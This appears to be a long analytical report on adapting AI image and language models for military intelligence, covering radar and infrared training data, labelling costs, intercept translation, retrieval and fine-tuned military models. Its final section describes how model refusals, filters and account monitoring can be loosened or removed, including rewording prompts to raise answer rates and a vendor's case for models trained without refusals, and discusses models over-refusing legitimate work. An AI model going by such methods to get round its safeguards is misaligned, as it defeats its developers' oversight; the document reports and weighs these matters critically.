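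Training on unlabelled radar images greatly improves how well image models handle radar. In self-supervised training, a model learns from the images alone, for example by producing similar descriptions of two altered copies of the same picture. Inkawhich continued training DINOv2, a model first trained on photographs, this way on about 110,000 public radar images, which raised its average score from 29.5 to 61.6 percent. *SAMBA* (2026) also describes a radar model trained first on photographs and then on unlabelled radar images, and *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) uses a photo-trained model to guide the training of a radar classifier.

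To find out how many labels such a model still needs, Inkawhich, a US Air Force researcher, used ATRNet-STAR, a public set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. The dataset comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that each model identified correctly after LoRA fine-tuning, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

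| Labelled images per vehicle type | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, photographs only | 14.8 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 61.5 | 91.8 |
| With 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other collections | 22.1 | 34.2 | 45.5 | 60.5 | 90.1 |
| With a further 68,000 unlabelled images from ATRNet-STAR itself | 51.7 | 65.4 | 74.3 | 82.7 | 96.1 |

Pretraining on general radar images helped only when labels were very scarce. By 100 labels per type, the model pretrained on photographs alone performed just as well. Unlabelled images from the same sensor and places helped far more. With them, 25 labels per type did slightly better than 100 without them, or 1,000 labels instead of 4,000 for 40 types. Forces that already operate a radar have a stock of such images, unlike those that have to rely on public collections.

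These scores overstate how well the models would perform in a new theatre of operations, because the training and test images came from the same places. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the missing vehicle 63 percent of the time, because it had learned which patch of ground went with which vehicle. On MSTAR, a set of ten military vehicles from the 1990s that researchers still use as a standard test, the figure was 73 percent.

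Relying on the background makes a network less accurate in new places. One network was right 96.8 percent of the time in the scenes it had trained on but 22.8 percent of the time in new ones. Hiding the background raised the second score to 30.8 percent. SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more and scored 16.8 percent in the new scenes.

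Training on unlabelled images of the new place may help. In Inkawhich's version of this test, his model pretrained on general radar images scored 27.1 percent after LoRA. The model also trained on unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images, including some from the test scenes, scored 47.6 percent, which is a big improvement but still means it was wrong more often than right.

Viewing angle causes similar trouble. With a fixed amount of training data, Shaya found that average accuracy was 57 percent when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. The most worrying result came from incomplete reference collections. When most vehicle types had training images at the new angle and a few did not, the network identified the missing types only 9 percent of the time at a 45-degree gap, and it labelled nearly 90 percent of their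 images as one of the vehicles it had been trained on at that angle. An analyst would see a system that performs well on most vehicles but confidently mislabels the missing types as familiar ones. Because the angle of every radar image is on record, Shaya suggests the simple precaution of having software send the image to a person whenever the gap is large.

### Infrared and drone video

An infrared camera records heat, so the same lorry looks different with its engine running, after an hour in the sun, or on a cold morning. A colour photograph captures little of this. *Match the Amplitude, Not the Layout* (2026) states that photo-trained models lack knowledge of thermal images and that fine-tuning them on small infrared datasets damages what they had learned. *FusionNet* (2025) reports that starting from photo-trained weights lowered accuracy on thermal images compared with training from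 scratch.

The second result probably depends on the fine-tuning method. The *FusionNet* experiments froze the network's inner layers and trained only the upper ones, so the features learned from photographs could not adapt. In Inkawhich's radar tests, DINOv2 likewise did poorly while frozen and much better once LoRA could alter its inner layers. Photo-trained weights can be a decent starting point for a different type of sensor if fine-tuning can change the inner layers enough.

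Local images then make the biggest difference. Researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a vehicle detector built on DINOv2 with infrared drone images from three public datasets (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026, *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*). They tested it on two other datasets, using a score out of 100 that rewards finding vehicles, avoiding false alarms and drawing tight boxes around the vehicles.

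| Added training images from the test dataset | Similar viewpoint | Much lower altitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour images turned grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Best mix of grey and artificial infrared images | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| Real infrared images | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Adding about 1,000 real infrared images doubled the detector's score on the low-altitude dataset. Eker and colleagues made the artificial images by training image generators to turn colour drone photographs into plausible infrared pictures. Mixed with greyscale versions of the photographs, these recovered about 70 percent of the benefit of real images on the first dataset and 60 percent on the second. That could save weeks for a unit that has colour video of an area but no infrared video. However, the generator must keep every object in the same place. One generator sometimes moved the vehicles, so the bounding boxes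 no longer matched them, and the detector performed worse than with no added images.

An hour of drone video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 potential training images, but most are nearly identical, so Eker and colleagues kept only every tenth frame of one dataset. Another dataset had labels for just one object in each sequence, so they used software to draw boxes around the other vehicles and then corrected the boxes by hand. They manually checked the labels of more than 28,000 image pairs across all five datasets.

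Understanding a scene takes further work. In *Drone-PUR*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) identify subtle attributes and changing viewpoints as difficulties in drone scenes, alongside the familiar problem of small objects. They adapted the general model Qwen3-VL to these scenes in several stages. Fine-tuning models on a single skill, such as perceiving details or reasoning about them, improved other skills only in some cases. A unit that trains a model to spot vehicles should therefore not assume that it will also get better at explaining what the vehicles are doing.

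### What labels cost

Radar images are harder to label than photographs because they need a specialist, who often also has to know from another source what was standing there. Liu and colleagues solved this problem by placing the vehicles themselves. A contractor in Beijing flew a radar drone over them at four viewing angles, mostly at night, and labelled the images using ordinary photographs and records of where each vehicle stood. The project ran from April 2023 to October 2024. Liu and colleagues count 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

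An army cannot stage an adversary's newest launcher to collect training images of it, but simulated images can fill part of the gap. In Inkawhich's tests, the best model fine-tuned only on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles identified real images of them 89 percent of the time. However, the simulations depended on detailed knowledge of well-known vehicles, and an army lacks that knowledge for a new one.

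The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) buys labels in bulk. In September 2024 NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, its largest labelling contract so far, worth up to $708 million over as much as seven years. Maven, which the agency took over from the Pentagon, is one of the programmes that will use the labels. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* reports that agency officials call Sequoia the US government's largest AI labelling project. Spending the full amount over seven years would average about $100 million a year, more than the roughly $70 million total cost of Maven's first version, but actual orders may be much smaller.

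NGA's data labeling contract alone took a year. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that NGA awarded it in September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a company founded in 2020 to label sensitive and classified data. By October 2026 the company had 150 employees in Virginia, according to Newsroom America.

AI is starting to do some of this work too. *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Enabled Intelligence brought in another company, Seekr, to build AI agents that speed up labelling and quality checks while keeping to a 95 percent accuracy standard. These are the companies' own promises. Labels that are wrong 5 percent of the time may be good enough for training, but they are far too inaccurate for measuring a false-alarm rate of one in thousands. For that, people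 would have to recheck every image where the model and the label disagree.

### Hours of training, months of preparation

Training a model for a narrow task on optical images probably takes hours. In the simplest version of MilChat, the model went through 301 images three times on four data-centre chips. In the final reinforcement-learning stage, it generated about 6,000 answers on eight chips. Köksal and Alatan give no running times, but these are small jobs for such hardware. GeoSolver's checker went through 2 million examples twice on four chips, which more likely took days.

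An expert can check a few hundred images in days. At two minutes each, 500 candidates would take about 17 hours. MilChat could proceed this quickly because hobbyists had already published the coordinates. For a type of site that nobody has mapped, analysts would first have to find examples, which could take far longer than checking them.

Adapting a model to a new sensor or a new object takes months. Liu and colleagues needed a year and a half to cover 40 vehicle types that they could buy or borrow. Large agencies with archives of their own radar and infrared images can avoid much of this delay, especially if they use unlabelled images to reduce the number of labels they need. A smaller force with a newly bought sensor has no such archive, and public datasets will help it only as far as their angles, altitudes and landscapes resemble its own.

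Much of this delay occurs only once. When a better model comes out, the unit can retrain it on the images it has already labelled, so the second adaptation may take days even if the first took a year. The unit still has to measure the new model's error rates, because the old ones do not carry over.

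## Language models for intelligence analysis

Language models usually need less adaptation than image models because a patrol report resembles ordinary internet text far more than a radar image resembles a photograph. For much of their reading and writing, analysts can give a general model instructions and start the same day. Engineers add retrieval when the answer is in documents that were not in the model's training data. They fine-tune mainly for unusual language, such as a spoken dialect or text full of Army abbreviations.

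### Translating and transcribing speech

Software processes an intercepted phone call by transcribing it and then translating the text, though some models do both at once. Armed forces can start with a ready-made commercial model. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, reported that the Israeli military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance. By March 2024, the military was using AI from Microsoft and OpenAI nearly 200 times as much as before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Such growth in five months would have been unlikely if every use had required a newly trained model.

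The speed came with errors. OpenAI has acknowledged that its speech model, Whisper, can produce sentences that nobody spoke. The Israeli military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check the translations, but one intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues about targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. An analyst who reads only the Hebrew can't notice such a mistake without the extra step of going back to the recording.

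Arabic is a hard case because newspapers and officials use standard Arabic, while families on the phone speak dialects that seldom appear in print. Vergyri, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2005), in *Development of a Conversational Telephone Speech Recognizer for Levantine Arabic*, had to treat the dialects of the eastern Mediterranean as a new task when they adapted an existing speech recogniser. *NADI 2025* (2025), the report of a research competition on Arabic dialects, still described a large gap between real-world usage and systems trained on classical and standard Arabic. MBZUAI's *How dialectal pretraining improves Arabic automatic speech recognition* describes the remedy of training the speech model on dialect recordings from the start.

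Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, applied the same remedy to a language model on a large scale. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the army set up a team to explore such models when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an offline system. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a lecture that existing models could handle only standard Arabic. The unit therefore began training its own model on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted Palestinian conversations. Even calls with no intelligence value, such as one asking a friend to come outside the school, were useful for training because transcripts of such talk hardly exist online.

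Progress was slow until the Gaza war, when the unit called up reservists from technology companies. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, about two years after the team began work, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had deployed it. Few other forces could gather such data, and there are good reasons not to. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the unit was using highly personal information from people who were not suspected of anything to build a tool that could later help cast suspicion on them.

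Smaller models already in use at Unit 8200 translate intercepts into Hebrew, so commanders in the West Bank can read them without going through the unit's language centres. Intelligence sources said that arrests rose significantly. The language centres had been a bottleneck, but linguists there might also have caught mistakes.

Sayedoff described models that are now several generations old. Current general models probably handle dialects better, and a unit whose linguists have already transcribed a few hundred calls could test this in days.

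### Sorting and summarising reports

Adapting a model to label and summarize reports usually takes only instructions, because the prompt contains all the information the model needs. An analyst might ask the model to label each report "roads", "weather" or "crime" and summarize it in two sentences. If the reports are full of abbreviations, the analyst can add a glossary to the instructions in minutes.

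In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) describe how their US Army analysis centre used T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, before ChatGPT existed. The centre used it to summarise documents and group them by topic on classified networks during a large Army experiment. T0 handled many of the documents but struggled with Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment, which led the centre to fine-tune its own model, TRACLM.

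Early models could also process only short texts. The third version of TRACLM takes at most 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words, and Ruiz and Sell noticed that its output contained more fabricated information as the text approached that limit. They ruled out using it to summarise long transcripts. This particular problem went away with time, because current general models accept far longer texts.

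When a model sorts reports, its most dangerous error is labeling an important one as unimportant, because an analyst may never open it. To estimate how often this happens, someone has to read a random sample of the rejected reports.

### Answering questions from an archive

Retrieval is the natural choice for an archive because new documents arrive every day and the analyst needs to see where an answer came from. The instructions usually tell the model to answer only from the passages the search found and to cite them.

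Suppose an aid organisation wants to know whether a 12-tonne food lorry can cross the Mill Lane bridge on Wednesday, and the archive holds three reports.

- Monday, 9:00, from a patrol: the bridge is closed because of flooding.
- Tuesday, 10:00, from the town council: the bridge has reopened to vehicles under 3.5 tonnes.
- Tuesday, 16:00, from a lorry driver: police turned the lorry back because the bridge is closed.

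According to two of the three reports, including the latest, the bridge is closed. A model that relied on the majority or on the newest report would be right about the lorry only by luck, and would wrongly conclude that an ambulance car couldn't cross. A good answer would be that the lorry probably can't cross, because the council has reopened the bridge only to light vehicles and the driver's experience fits that limit, though no report covers Wednesday.

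If the council's notice had called the bridge "the river crossing", the search might have missed it. The model would then have reported, with two accurate citations, that the bridge was closed to everyone. Fine-tuning the model on Monday's archive would not have helped, because the bridge reopened on Tuesday.

*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) tested search and reading separately, on 415 public reports from think tanks, parliaments, aid groups and other bodies. BM25, a decades-old search method that compares words, put a passage from the right report among its top ten results for about 97 percent of questions. BM25 had an advantage because the researchers had used it in building the test, but a fairly small open-weight search model did as well and beat the commercial ones. Reports and questions tend to share distinctive names, so matching words is often enough to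 find the right report.

Finding all the evidence was harder. BM25 recovered 89 percent of the needed passages for factual questions and 78 percent for questions about risks. If it had an independent 89 percent chance of finding each of the three bridge reports, it would find all three about 70 percent of the time.

The systems were worse at answering questions from passages than at finding the passages. To rule out search errors, Solopova and colleagues gave six open-weight models the right passages, then had GPT-5.4 grade the answers. The best model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, gave flawed answers to 28 percent of factual questions, 38 percent of comparisons, 47 percent of questions that required an inference and 70 percent of questions about risks. Many of these flaws were minor, but about 9 percent of all its answers contained badly unsupported facts or figures. The 70 percent figure is uncertain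 because a sample of 250 questions with the same mix as the full set would include only about 11 on risks. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

Llama 3.3 made things up even when it had the right passages, which contradicts a common claim about retrieval. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, an Army programme manager, writes that retrieval is a safety feature that prevents a model from making things up, because the model is not allowed to answer from memory. Citations do make such errors easier to find, if somebody checks them.

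Stackpole recommends both retrieval and fine-tuning on classified documents. Fine-tuning is good at changing how a model reads and writes, while retrieval supplies the facts. When the Army replaces a manual, a clerk can swap the file in a document store in a minute, but a model tuned on the old manual may keep giving the old answer. A retrieval system can also leave out documents that a user is not cleared to read, but engineers have no dependable way to keep the contents of those documents out of the answers of a model trained on them.

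### Drafting assessments

In an assessment, the writer goes beyond the sources to judge what is likely and how certain that judgment is. Engineers who use language models to draft assessments usually build on retrieval and split the writing into stages. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) did this for reports on simulated battles. A single prompt did not produce a good report, so the researchers had a model extract the data, analyse it in steps and check its own work. The resulting reports scored higher than those of the baseline method, and the researchers did not need to train a model.

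Fine-tuning is used mainly to adjust style. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, based Defense Llama on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 and announced it in November 2024. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) lists military doctrine, humanitarian law and Pentagon policy among the training material. Engineers first trained the model on example answers, many of them built from the intelligence agencies' existing style guides, and then used people's preferences to adjust its tone. The company also wanted the model to refuse fewer military questions.

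DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reports that Scale AI had tuned the model over the previous year. But Meta released Llama 3, which Defense Llama is based on, only in April 2024, so the work on Llama 3 took less than seven months. Some military staff were already using Defense Llama on classified networks when Scale AI announced it.

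The public evidence for Defense Llama's quality is a sales demonstration. The model was asked which tactics Iran had used against coalition forces and produced several paragraphs on missiles, cyberattacks and naval forces. Scale AI's own manager vouched for the answer, and the company's announcement contains no test scores. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised Scale AI's contract for sifting data and assisting decisions from $100 million to $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The increase is good evidence of demand for the company's services, but it reveals little about how well Defense Llama performs.

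A model's draft can have the right style and still be bad analysis. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, criticize existing tests for relying on multiple-choice questions and word-overlap scores. Their own test follows the work of cyberattack analysts from choosing which reports to pursue, through a deeper search, to writing the final product. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) surveys research in this area and found only one study that had graded reports rigorously. In that study, models could produce structured drafts in the first two stages, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on who was behind a complex attack. None of the surveyed papers measured whether people who used AI made better or faster decisions.

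### TRACLM: three days of training

Ruiz and Sell give the clearest account of how long it takes to fine-tune a military language model. They downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified documents from the Army's publications website. The documents contain about 80 million tokens, or roughly 60 million words, compared with the 100 billion words reported for Unit 8200.

They made three versions. For the first, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to continue the text of the documents, but it could not follow instructions reliably. The second started from a larger model, Llama 2, and included general examples of questions and answers, but it struggled with follow-up questions. For the third, they used a bigger open model to turn the documents into about 500,000 questions and answers, mixed these with 300,000 general ones, and trained Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model, on the combined set.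 Training took 26 hours on four data-centre chips, or about 72 hours including generating the questions.

The tuned model, TRACLM, learned military vocabulary. When asked about supplying an armoured brigade, it correctly explained that Class III supplies are fuel and Class V are ammunition. Zephyr, a general model also built on Mistral 7B, wrongly described Class III as consumables and Class V as repair parts. On 577 multiple-choice questions from Army officer courses, TRACLM scored 69.9 percent and Mistral's own general-purpose version scored 60.8 percent.

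But the untuned Llama 3 8B, a new general model of about the same size, scored 72.9 percent on the same questions. Its lead over TRACLM is only about 17 questions and could be chance, so the two are best treated as equal. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the same month Ruiz and Sell collected their second batch of documents. A team that waited for Llama 3 instead of tuning its own model would have had one that did equally well on the exam.

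TRACLM still led on three of four other Army tests. Its largest lead was in judging whether one sentence follows another in a text, where it scored 85.6 percent against 59.5 percent for Llama 3. Familiarity with the style of military documents helps a model on such tests. That familiarity is useful, but it is not the same as doing an analyst's work.

### EdgeRunner 20B against GPT-5

The strongest published case for a small tuned model came from a vendor, EdgeRunner AI, which sells models that run on a user's own laptop or server without a network connection. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. By October, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, all EdgeRunner employees, had tuned it on 1.6 million question-and-answer records made from military documents and websites, as they report in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025).

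The team produced the records with a chain of language models. One summarised each document, and another used the summary as context to write questions and answers about each piece of the document. A third model approved, corrected or discarded each pair. The team then used more than 40 full training runs to find good settings. Training on artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning made the results worse, probably because the aim was to add knowledge and the model could already reason.

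FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, then one of the strongest models available, on four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort. They published only relative errors. The table, calculated from those figures, shows how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner 20B made than GPT-5 at the same level of effort.

| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
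|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mostly infantry | 180 | −5% | −27% | −35% (win) |
| Combat medic | 446 | −8% | +32% | +69% (loss) |
| Cyber operations | 142 | +24% | +39% | −9% |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | +5% (loss) | −5% (win) | −5% (win) |

Only the five results marked as a win or a loss are statistically significant; the other seven are ties. This is impressive for a model that fits on a good laptop. EdgeRunner 20B also did about as well as the original gpt-oss-20b on six standard tests of general ability, except in school mathematics at low reasoning effort.

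The claim of "Parity with GPT-5" in the paper's title is nevertheless too strong. A tie here means only that the test did not detect a difference between the models, which is more likely with few questions. EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 on cyber operations at medium effort, and this counts as a tie because there were only 142 questions. Since the absolute scores are secret, a reader can't tell whether the models were wrong 5 percent of the time or 40 percent.

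The company also wrote the tests and keeps them private, though US military staff and civil servants may ask to audit them. A language model graded the answers. The same kind of AI pipeline produced the training data and the questions for three of the four tests. Army officers vetted the questions and the team removed close duplicates, but the tuned model had still been trained on questions of a very similar kind. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber test from scratch, and it is one of the two tests on which EdgeRunner 20B had no wins.

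All four tests mainly cover doctrine, procedure and technical knowledge that a soldier could look up, such as how to treat a wound or what a manual prescribes. None requires the model to weigh conflicting reports or estimate how confident an analyst should be, so they are weak evidence of how well it would do intelligence work.

### Tuning a small model or waiting for the next one

A large general model with retrieval is usually the better choice for a headquarters with a reliable connection to an approved cloud service. It is available sooner, it needs no training data, and the next release will probably improve it. A year after the EdgeRunner tests, GPT-5 is well behind the best general models. Smaller models also did worse at analysis in *GeopoliticalQA*. The three smallest averaged 2.35 out of 3 and the three larger ones 2.53, with the widest gap on questions that required reasoning.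 Two of the small models often refused to answer even though they had been given the evidence. Size was not the only factor, since a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters did as well as Llama with 70 billion.

A ship that has lost its satellite link cannot use a cloud model, however capable the model is. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* quotes an investor in military start-ups who would rather have a model 85 percent as capable on a disrupted battlefield network than GPT-5 in an unreachable data centre. Most people making this case sell or finance local models, but their concern about data centres is reasonable, since Iran has targeted an Amazon data centre in Bahrain.

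Speed and cost also favour local models for some work. FitzGerald and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20b at 262 tokens per second on a desktop graphics card and 23 on a light laptop, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. They put the cloud cost of ordinary questions at about $249 a year per user. That is little reason to switch to a local model, but a cloud model that checks incoming data every minute, day and night, would cost $14,454 a year. Their comparison leaves out the price of the local hardware.

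A unit can run a model locally without fine-tuning it. The published military results for EdgeRunner 20B include no score for the untuned gpt-oss-20b, so they don't show how much fine-tuning on 1.6 million records helped. They also don't show how either model would do with the relevant manual in its input, although EdgeRunner's product has retrieval built in. A buyer should first ask how the two models compare when both have the manual. If the untuned model with a good document store does as well, a unit can skip the fine-tuning and replace the model whenever a better one appears.

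If tuning does help, the unit can reuse its training data on each new open-weight model, as it can with labelled images. Retraining TRACLM this way would take 26 hours. Doctrine is the least valuable data to collect for this purpose, because much of it is public and general developers can train on it too. Transcribed calls in a rare dialect are likely to stay useful much longer, because general developers cannot download them.

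## Refusals and other safeguards built into the models

A model that can do a task may still refuse it because it treats the request as unsafe or forbidden. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A model is unlikely to refuse to translate a call about a closed bridge, but targeting support consists largely of questions about weapons, attacks and people to be killed.

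A model also cannot check who is asking. A question about where an armed group hides its roadside bombs reads the same whether the asker is a soldier who has to find them or someone who wants to plant one. A public service has to allow for both. A military customer issues the accounts and knows who its users are, so it has a reasonable case for different settings. Whether it can get them depends on where the safeguards are implemented and who controls them.

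### Where the safeguards sit

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. This behaviour is stored in the model's parameters, so it remains wherever the model is run, including on a classified network or an offline laptop. Removing it requires altering the parameters, which only someone who holds them can do.

A filter is a program, separate from the model, that reads each request or answer and blocks some of them. The service's operator can loosen a filter for all customers or only some, without changing the model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offers "reduced blocking classifiers" to security professionals who pass its verification programme.

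In account-level monitoring, the provider looks for patterns across many requests, which it can do only if it can see the traffic. One question about an airfield's fuel tanks means little, but 300 such questions from a new account might lead the provider to suspend it.

The table gives the party that can normally change each safeguard.

| | Public online service | Closed model on a government cloud | Open-weight model on the customer's machine |
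|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer, by supplying another version | Customer |
| Filters | Developer or cloud company | Whoever the contract names | Customer |
| Account monitoring | Developer or cloud company | Government, unless the developer has access | Customer |

The middle column varies most. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment in which the company runs and updates the filters itself and involves staff with security clearances. By contrast, Anthropic said in a court filing that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company cannot see how it is used or shut it down, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The Pentagon had reasons to contest this, since it was arguing that Anthropic might sabotage its systems. Yet at a hearing in March 2026, the government conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic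 could update the model without the government's consent, though it said an audit was under way, according to S&P Global.

So the developer of a closed model on a government cloud may keep a lot of control or almost none. How much it keeps can also depend on whether the customer gets the model through a reseller. The Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure before it had its own contract with OpenAI, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI's policies did not apply to that use.

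### 221 questions chosen to provoke refusals

The best public measurement of military refusals comes from EdgeRunner AI, the vendor whose small tuned model roughly matched GPT-5 on the company's own tests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, March 2026) reports how 31 public models responded to 221 questions. US Army veterans, chiefly one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote the questions without AI help. Each question had to be realistic, fairly common in military work, and likely to make a model refuse.

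Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second language model classified the reply as a refusal, a deflection into generalities, or a statement that the first model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank replies separately because these probably came from filters outside the model.

They also had three models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the 1,500 that scored best. The table gives percentages for nine of the tested models. The first three columns cover the veterans' questions, and most of the remaining responses to those questions are deflections.

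| Model | Answered | Refused | Blank | Answered, AI-written variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 1.4 | 86.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.0 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 33.5 | 12.8 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 0.0 | 65.1 |
| Command R+ | 17.5 | 80.8 | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
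| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 97.3 | 0.5 | 15.2 |

The veterans picked questions that they expected models to refuse, so these rates don't measure how often models refuse ordinary military work. Suppose an analyst sends 500 prompts a month and 10 of them resemble the ones in the study. GPT-5.2 would refuse nine or ten of those. If it answered everything else, its refusal rate for the month would be about 2 percent. Nobody has published the share of such questions among an analyst's prompts, and it surely differs between someone who summarises road reports and someone who works on strikes.

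The last column is a further reason for caution, because all 31 models answered more of the AI-written variations than of the originals. Command R+ answered 17.5 percent of the originals and 69.3 percent of the variations, so using a different set of plausible questions can evidently change a model's result almost fourfold.

The answer rates may also overstate how useful the models were. A reply that dodged the question without using any of the listed phrases counted as an answer, and the test did not check whether answers were correct. Evasive replies can waste more of an analyst's time than refusals, because the analyst has to read several paragraphs of generalities.

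The figures also don't carry over to government versions or to the newest models. The researchers tested only models on general sale and a few of their own, and GPT-5.2 is well behind OpenAI's current flagship. Refusal rates don't rise or fall steadily as models improve. The older GPT-4.1, for example, refused 87 percent. A setting can matter more than a model generation, and turning on step-by-step reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast doubled its refusals.

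The study establishes that models respond very differently to the same awkward questions, and that a buyer can't predict these responses from a model's general ability. A unit would have to test the models on its own questions, which is quick because the method needs only a list of prompts and a second model to sort the replies.

Refusals do the most damage when nobody is checking for them. Suppose software summarises 10,000 reports overnight and the model refuses 50 of them. Those 50 are likely to include the most violent reports, which may be the ones the commander most needs. If the software skips blank or refused replies without a warning, the morning summary will look complete. A count of missing replies is easy to add, but someone has to think of adding it.

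### Military documents did not teach the model to answer

Training on 1.6 million military questions and answers barely changed how often EdgeRunner's model refused. The untuned gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0 percent of the veterans' 221 test questions. EdgeRunner 20B, the military version built on it, refused 96.7 percent, a difference of less than one question.

The extra training taught the model more about military subjects but did not change its tendency to decline, probably because learning what a manual prescribes is largely separate from learning when to decline. Another of the company's models, tuned from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2, answered 64 percent. The choice of starting model probably accounts for most of the difference, but FitzGerald and colleagues did not report a score for the untuned Mistral, so the effect of tuning on that model is unknown.

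Anyone who has a model's parameters can greatly reduce its refusals, with some loss of accuracy. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that armed forces need models trained for military use from an early stage, without the examples that teach a model to refuse military requests. They would keep other protections, such as those for personal information. Their employer sells military models, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion. The study has no results for the obvious alternative, in which the original developer makes a government version of its own model.

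### Government versions

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for US national security customers, agencies working at the highest level of classification were already using them. The company said the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". An ordinary model may refuse to process a page marked Secret because that marking suggests a leak on the public internet. Nearly every page on a classified network has a classification marking, so a model that refused these pages would be useless for summarising the morning's reports.

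In its lawsuit against the Pentagon, Anthropic described Claude Gov as less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis that the company would prohibit for civilians. Anthropic has published no refusal rates for these models, so the size of the change is unknown. The company had an interest in appearing accommodating, but the Pentagon was using the product and could have contradicted the description.

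OpenAI's offer was less clear. In June 2025 it promised custom models for national security organisations on a limited basis, DefenseScoop reported. It later announced a "custom" ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, but *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that this was the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with the standard guardrails, and that it could still refuse requests. The customisation may have been mainly the government cloud and data protection.

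### Did OpenAI promise "minimal refusal rates"?

In September 2026 The Intercept published contract documents it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. One of them, amendment P00003, listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It did not define "minimal" or list the requests the models should accept.

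OpenAI's spokesman said this was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

There is fairly good evidence against them. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. A separate page, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the version with the disputed clause was the executed one, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said yes.

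The lawyer withdrew this within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Days later the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. This sequence is consistent with either a clerical mistake that OpenAI noticed or an embarrassed customer. A Pentagon official promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.

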